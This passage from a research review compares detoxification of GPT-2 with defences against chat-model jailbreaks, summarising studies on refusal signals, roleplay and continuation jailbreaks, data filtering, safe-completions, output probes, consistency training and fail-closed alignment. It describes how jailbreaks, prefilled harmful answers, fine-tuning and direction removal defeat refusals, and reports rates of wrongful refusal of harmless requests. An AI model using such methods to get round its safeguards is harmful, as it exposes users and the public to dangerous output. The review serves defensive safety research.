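On a harmless prompt, it penalises either signal for being above zero. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the activations during the answer. They also train the model on written refusals and use a KL penalty to keep its harmless answers close to the original ones. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

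| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen-2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Hidden in code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Wrong refusals on XSTest, the set of harmless questions that look harmful, also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered average attack success to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, but raised wrong refusals to 24% and 34%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the examples, and tying the signals together mainly helps the model tell which requests to refuse.

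Requests hidden in code are the exception. The method strengthens a signal that the model already has, and these requests produce almost none. If the training had merely made the model more reluctant to answer anything, the model would probably have refused more of these requests too.

It is less clear where recognition has to happen, because training the signals only in the request, or only during the answer, lowered average attack success about as much as doing both. Chua and colleagues didn't try attacks designed around their method, and an attacker who can fine-tune the model could undo it with about 160 harmful examples.

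### Taking a roleplay prompt apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided persona prompts into three parts: the persona, the scenario around the request, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, using four roleplay prompts, two sets of harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each request, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format.

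The complete prompts lowered average refusal rates from 41–99%, depending on the model and request set, to 0–10%. The persona had the smallest effect. Without it, adding the scenario to the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points, and adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.

To follow the harm signal through the prompt, Chowdhury and colleagues measured the average difference in activations between harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. Let r be this difference without roleplay and δ the difference with it. The share of the signal that survives is

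(δ · r) / (r · r)

which is 1 if roleplay leaves the signal intact and 0 if nothing remains along the original direction. For requests that the model stopped refusing, the share in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the answer. When the model kept refusing despite the roleplay, the share at those opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

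This looks like a broken link between recognising harm and refusing. However, part of the contrast arises because the models process text in order. The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the signal in the activations there. The persona and much of the scenario come before the request, and the signal persisted with those too. The comparison is also complicated by a difference in prompts, since three of the models had a system message with the plain requests and none with the roleplay. Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern.

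Changing the activations where the answer begins also changed the models' behavior. On requests not used to choose these edits, and without a persona, removing the scenario's average effect lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the suffix's average effect lowered it by 11 to 35 points. But removing the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma. An edit that repaired a link from harm to refusal should have left harmless requests mostly unaffected. The experiments establish that the state at the start of the answer controls refusal, but not how information about harm normally gets there, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

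### Attention heads for refusing and for continuing

Unlike these studies, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for a tendency to continue text. It used a jailbreak that makes a chat model treat a harmful request as text to continue, and examined *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

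They first ran the model on a version of the prompt that it refused and replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output from the jailbroken version. A few heads changed the next-token probabilities far more than the rest. They then switched these heads off one at a time during the jailbreak. If the attack succeeded more often without a head, they called it a *safety head*, and if it succeeded less often, a *continuation head*. Finally, they multiplied the output of three heads of either kind by five. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

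| Set of harmful requests | Unchanged | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

A handful of heads can thus move the same model most of the way from refusing to complying, or back. The directions of these effects are not very surprising, because the researchers had sorted the heads by their effect on attack success. The label "continuation" is an interpretation. Deng and colleagues didn't test whether these heads help the model continue harmless text, or whether they have the same function in the base model. If they do, this would be some of the best evidence for continuity, because it would link a jailbreak to a mechanism learned in pretraining.

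Safety heads seem to do different things in different models. Deng and colleagues used the test in which a model says whether a request could cause harm. Switching off Llama-2's safety heads lowered the share of harmful requests it identified from 89% to 52%, so these heads help it recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching off the safety heads made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold lowered the share from 97% to 45%. The Qwen heads apparently promote refusing, and this test counts a refusal word as a failure to spot the harm. The refusal direction had the same effect in the bomb example.

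The researchers also based a defence on this competition. They add α(z₁ − z₂) to the model's ordinary token scores, where z₁ are the scores with the safety heads amplified and z₂ are the scores with the continuation heads amplified. This is the DExperts formula, with two altered copies of one model in place of the expert and anti-expert. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell from 26% to 11% for Llama-2 and from 36% to 9% for Qwen. With randomly chosen heads, it fell only to 24% and 30% respectively, so the choice of heads matters.

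The study covers one kind of jailbreak on two 7-billion-parameter models, and it cut answers off after 32 tokens. That is long enough to see whether a model has started to comply, but usually too short to tell whether the answer would have been useful.

### What GPT-2 had instead

Detoxified GPT-2 had no obvious counterpart to the harmfulness direction found in chat models at the end of a request. It had a direction for toxic text, but its training didn't connect that direction to declining, because it was never given requests to answer. Further pretraining lowered the log-odds of toxic text by about the same amount after hostile and harmless openings. A chat model's processing before it answers depends on the request, and researchers can make the model refuse to give a cake recipe by adding the harmfulness direction to its activations.

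Some of that signal probably comes from pretraining. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study, extracted harmfulness directions from 39 versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B saved during training. Steering the finished chat model with directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect, while directions from any stage after pretraining had a much stronger one. A base model therefore seems to learn part of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests from ordinary text. Later training either makes that distinction clearer or increases its effect on the answer.

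The continuity argument can't explain jailbreaks that hide the harm, as rewriting and code seem to. In terms of the earlier equation, the penalty on harmful answers disappears because the model no longer detects anything to penalise. The argument better explains the jailbreak that Deng and colleagues studied, where the tendency to continue the text appears to outweigh a refusal the model would otherwise have given. Persona prompts fall somewhere between, because the model still detects the harm, as the case for a break requires, but the surrounding text determines whether that affects its answer. None of these experiments tried the jailbreaks on the models' base versions, which would help to separate the two explanations.

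## Which remedies and side effects carry over

If toxic continuations and jailbreaks have the same cause, a remedy for that cause should help against both, with similar side effects. Filtering training data and checking a model's output both began as detoxification methods and are still used on chat models. Several newer remedies have no clear counterpart in early detoxification work because they require a model that can already refuse.

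### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Gehman and colleagues called in 2020 for more careful selection of pretraining text. If the continuity argument is right, this should be the most thorough remedy, because a change of context cannot bring out something a model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. The full filter sent any document with at least two terms from a keyword list to a classifier, and discarded the documents the classifier flagged. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keywords caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

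The filtered models' lack of knowledge was hard to measure. The standard test on this subject offers four answers per question, and always picking the longest gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

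The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, whose safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps in earlier studies. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text.

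The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked best overall, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the subject, but this often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

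### Keeping toxic text in on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Lee and colleagues had found that training bypasses toxicity without removing it. Li, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the ability to produce toxic text stays in the model anyway, representing toxicity clearly may help later treatment target it. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of the open model Olmo on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan.

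They measure clarity by how far a feature overlaps with others. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, its *entanglement* is

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

A model with more features than dimensions cannot make all its feature directions perpendicular, so some must overlap. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, adding training examples of a rare feature made it less entangled with the others. Steering against that feature should then disturb the other features less.

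The table gives average toxicity scores on a 100-point scale for the Olmo models, with and without 4chan text equal to 10% of the training data.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
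| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but every treated model less toxic. Part of the advantage under steering is misleading, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The advantage under DPO is more convincing, because the two DPO models predicted ordinary text almost equally well.

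The evidence that this helps against jailbreaks is weak. Under strong steering, a token search succeeded on 38.5% of harmful requests to the 4chan model and 46% to the clean one. With 200 requests, that difference could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the search succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

### Why both results can be right

Filtering training data can do much more to keep specialised facts out of a model than to prevent abusive language. A model has to learn a laboratory technique from some source, which filtering can remove, but it can form insults from common words and pick up an abusive manner from milder text or from the prompt. The strictly filtered model that Welbl and colleagues trained in 2021 still had a toxicity probability of 41% when given toxic prompts.

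O'Brien and colleagues also measured a different outcome, what an attacker could restore, while Li and colleagues measured how much toxicity remained after a developer's treatment. A model trained partly on 4chan data may respond well to detoxification and still have more toxicity for an attacker to restore than a model trained without that data. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues did not try to undo the treatment with further training.

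The old advice to filter training data works better for dangerous knowledge than it did for toxicity. It is a poor substitute for refusal training, though, because a chat model must recognise abuse to decline requests for it, and the base models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting abuse.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models with *safe-completions*, which scores the answer and gives no credit for refusal in itself. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training is brittle because it makes the decision to answer depend on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 answered a dryly worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. The information requested was the same, so at least one of those decisions was wrong.

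Training begins with example answers of three kinds: full answers, partial answers that stay general, and refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by offering a good alternative. Suppose that a dangerous recipe scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the explanation. The formula has a possible weak point, since an answer that goes a little too far, with 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would beat all three.

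Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, judged answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about possibly illegal activity.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Answers judged more helpful than the other model's |
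|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version was slightly safer and much more helpful, as scored by an automatic grader on about 9,000 prompts. Safety improved on *dual-use* prompts, which look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. On openly malicious prompts, the safe-completion version was about as safe as the other model, though slightly less safe on those about illegal activity. Its helpfulness scores on malicious prompts were more than a point higher on a four-point scale, but the rubric gives a flat refusal the lowest score, so any model that stops refusing flatly will gain.

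Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. All these prompts came from ordinary use or a fixed test set, so the results indicate how the models respond to the public, but much less about how they respond to an attacker who keeps trying new prompts.

### How close this is to a toxicity score

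Safe-completion training returns to the idea, used in detoxification, of grading the text a model produces. This helps during training because a disguised request may hide the user's purpose, but the grader can detect dangerous details in the answer as easily as it could after a plain request. The finished model writes without the grader, so it must learn to predict which details would be penalized, and it can predict wrongly in contexts unlike its training.

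The grader has little in common with Perspective API, which scores a text in isolation. Yuan and colleagues' graders judge the answer together with the prompt, using a written policy for each category of harm. For illegal activity, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a rude joke can pass while a politely worded recipe for something harmful can fail. The helpfulness score also penalises evasive answers, which would do well on a toxicity score.

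The user's intent still matters under safe-completions. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable. Safe-completions thus combine the kind of measurement used in detoxification with a judgement about the request, which detoxification never made.

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) aims for similar answers without retraining. While the model reads the prompt, the method measures how well the model's activations match a refusal direction, and it intervenes if the average match is positive. It adds a refusal vector that fades as the answer proceeds, and a second vector that grows and favours explanations and alternatives. The paper reports more constructive answers from two open models, with no loss of usefulness on harmless prompts. Like PPLM, the method alters activations while the model writes, but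 whether it intervenes depends on the prompt. A jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal might therefore keep the method from switching on.

### Checking an answer as it grows

An output classifier is a separate program that reads an answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. It is the remedy that carries over most directly from the detoxification period, when Welbl and colleagues filtered continuations and chatbot developers filtered replies. Disguising a request doesn't help an attacker much against the classifier unless the answer is disguised too. But the classifier has to read everything again, and a user may see part of a harmful answer before the check finishes.

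In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) have a chat model check its own answer as it writes. Refusal training mostly affects the start of a reply, so much of its effect is tied to the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. At regular intervals, their method copies the unfinished answer and inserts those tokens again in the copy. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens on the copy, and the software stops the answer if they contain a refusal. In the other, the software uses a linear probe on the activations at the inserted tokens to determine whether to stop the answer.

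To test this, the researchers started models off with long harmful answers and recorded how often each defence intervened. The table shows the range of these rates across four sets of harmful requests for Gemma 2 9B, after 500 tokens of harmful answer. The last column shows each check's false alarms on the harmless questions in XSTest.

| Defence | Harmful answers stopped | False alarms on XSTest |
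|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | – |
| Extra training on recovery from harmful openings | 47–61% | – |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91–95% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 96–100% | 8.6% |
| Inserted tokens, model continues | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Inserted tokens, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The extra training is Qi and colleagues' method, which worked well on openings of up to 40 tokens but only about half the time here. It seems to have trained Gemma to recover from harmful openings of roughly the lengths used in training. The probe did best, and also cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from more than 50% to 2%. Its false-alarm rate does not include the 14% of XSTest questions that Gemma itself refused.

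Zhang and colleagues also found that the harm signal at the inserted tokens became clearer as the answer got longer, but the signal at the last written token did not. This supports the earlier evidence that a chat model can represent its own answer as harmful and keep writing. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still caught over 99% of harmful 100-token answers, whereas 50 steps had cut the extra training's success at that length from 90% to 10%.

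Half of this remedy could have worked on GPT-2. PPLM already read toxicity from GPT-2's activations during generation, and a program could have stopped the text when toxicity appeared. But GPT-2 had no assistant's turn and was not trained to refuse at the start of one, so inserting tokens would not have triggered a refusal.

### Training a model to ignore the disguise

*Consistency training* directly targets context override. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) take a harmful request that a model refuses when it is stated plainly but answers when it is disguised, and train the model to respond to the disguised version with its own refusal of the plain one. Because the model supplies the refusals, no one has to write new ones, and the training data stay up to date with the model's current behaviour.

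On one set of jailbreaks, this training lowered the attack success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, though some of the test disguises were of kinds used in training. A second version trains the model's activations on the disguised request to match those on the plain one. Averaged over two test sets, the attack success rate was 38.1% with this version and 5.7% with training on the answers.

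A hostile context cannot override training if the penalty on bad outputs rises with the pressure to produce them. Consistency training rewards this adjustment because it requires the model to behave as if the context had not changed. It is still unclear whether the adjustment extends to ways of disguising a request that the training did not include.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested this with a stronger opponent. In their version, the model being trained answers the disguised request in its own words. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores every token yₜ of that answer. Training reduces the average of

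log p(yₜ | disguised request, answer so far) − log p₀(yₜ | plain request, answer so far)

where p is the model in training and p₀ the frozen copy. This is a KL divergence, like the penalty in RLHF, except that the two models see different prompts. The model practises on answers that it would actually give, including its mistakes, while the older method has it copy a fixed set of refusals.

For each defended model, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model. This kind of attack succeeded on 97% of the test requests against undefended models. Against the new method it succeeded on at most about 1%, and against the older one on about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B. The paper's abstract gives the older method an average defence rate of 87%, but its results section implies about 95%. The older method also reduced the scores of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b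 to below 10% on three general tests, while the new one preserved much of the model's ability. With only 100 test requests per model, a difference of one or two successes means little. However, the attacker adapted to each defence, which nobody tried in the main detoxification experiments.

This remedy doesn't transfer back to the models of 2020. It requires that some part of the prompt should make no difference to the response, such as a fictional frame around a request for a weapon. A base model has to continue the whole text, so a good continuation must fit a hostile opening too. Training GPT-2 to continue an insult as if it were a recipe would reduce toxicity by making the model worse at continuing text, which is its only task.

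### Giving a model several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the finding that removing a single direction can stop a chat model from refusing. All six kinds of jailbreak they measured weakened the activations along this direction, by up to 83%. They call such a model *fail-open* because it complies when one part of its protection fails.

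In their training method, the researchers find a direction that controls refusal, remove it from the activations, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then find another direction, train with both removed, and continue this way for ten rounds. A KL term keeps the model close to the original on harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When the researchers instead removed only the newest direction in each round of training, removing all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97%.

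Average attack success was 1.6% across five models and six attacks. With the best competing method it was 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but that method refused more harmless requests. Three of the attacks searched for weaknesses in the defended models. One attack that did not do this still worked on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B, so a model with several ways to refuse can still comply with some disguised requests.

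DPO's detoxifying effect on GPT-2 was also widespread, but no part of that effect was enough on its own. Fail-closed training requires a distinct response that several mechanisms can each trigger, and a model trained only to use milder words has no such response.

### What detoxification cost minority users

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how detoxification affected harmless text. They tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2: further pretraining, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter. Their main measure was *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They compared inoffensive tweets in what they call White-Aligned English with equivalent tweets in African-American English, and with tweets that mention minority identities.

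PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those with identity terms. The untreated model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. That ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength. Few developers would choose such an extreme setting, but the gap widened with strength for every method whose strength the researchers varied.

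Human raters saw the same problem in the models' writing. They compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of plain GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse on African-American English in fluency, style and keeping to the topic, and all of them tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those minorities are unusually common in toxic text. A method that learns from such labels will steer away from the dialect and those words along with the abuse.

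### Refusing harmless requests

Chat models have a similar side effect when they refuse harmless questions because of alarming words. Coalson and Hong's results show how much this can vary. The table gives each model's average attack success over their six attacks and the share of XSTest questions it refused.

| Model | Attack success, before | After | Harmless questions refused, before | After |
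|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 28% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 6% | 4% |

The average refusal rate on these questions rose from about 8% to 20%. Coalson and Hong emphasise a compliance rate of 88.5%, which averages the results on XSTest and on a set of everyday requests that almost any model answers. They used only 50 XSTest questions, so each question accounts for two percentage points.

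Consistency training had the same side effect. After training on its own refusals, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. With the activation version of the training, it answered 88.3%, but that version stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to limit this effect, and expect that including them would help. HARC gives some support for this, since it also trained on harmless prompts and reduced both jailbreaks and wrong refusals.

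In both periods, then, training against harm also suppressed harmless text with similar surface features, and more pressure often made this worse. The people affected may differ. A user can see a wrong refusal and rephrase the question, whereas someone writing to a detoxified model in African-American English simply got worse text. XSTest varies the subject of its questions but not the dialect, so it can't be used to tell whether chat models refuse speakers of that dialect more often. Testing that would require making the same harmless requests in both dialects, as Xu and colleagues did with tweets.

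### How robust deployed models are

The models people use have improved, but unevenly. Outside reviewers graded answers on a four-point scale and gave GPT-5 half as many "unsafe" ratings, the lowest grade, as o3. They still placed about one in ten of GPT-5's answers on the unsafe side of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered two thirds of the jailbreaks in one test before Irpan and colleagues retrained it. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer than most models, but after 100 supplied tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time. Inserting the template tokens raised its refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 supplied tokens.

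Those models are from 2025, and newer ones have not improved steadily. Fable 5.1 was easier to attack than Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals in text did not carry over to robots.

The company that runs a model can monitor it with classifiers and probes and stop an answer partway through. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch those safeguards off, and can often undo its refusal training with a little fine-tuning. Filtering the pretraining data is the most durable of these remedies for open models, but it works only for knowledge that the user cannot look up and paste into the prompt.
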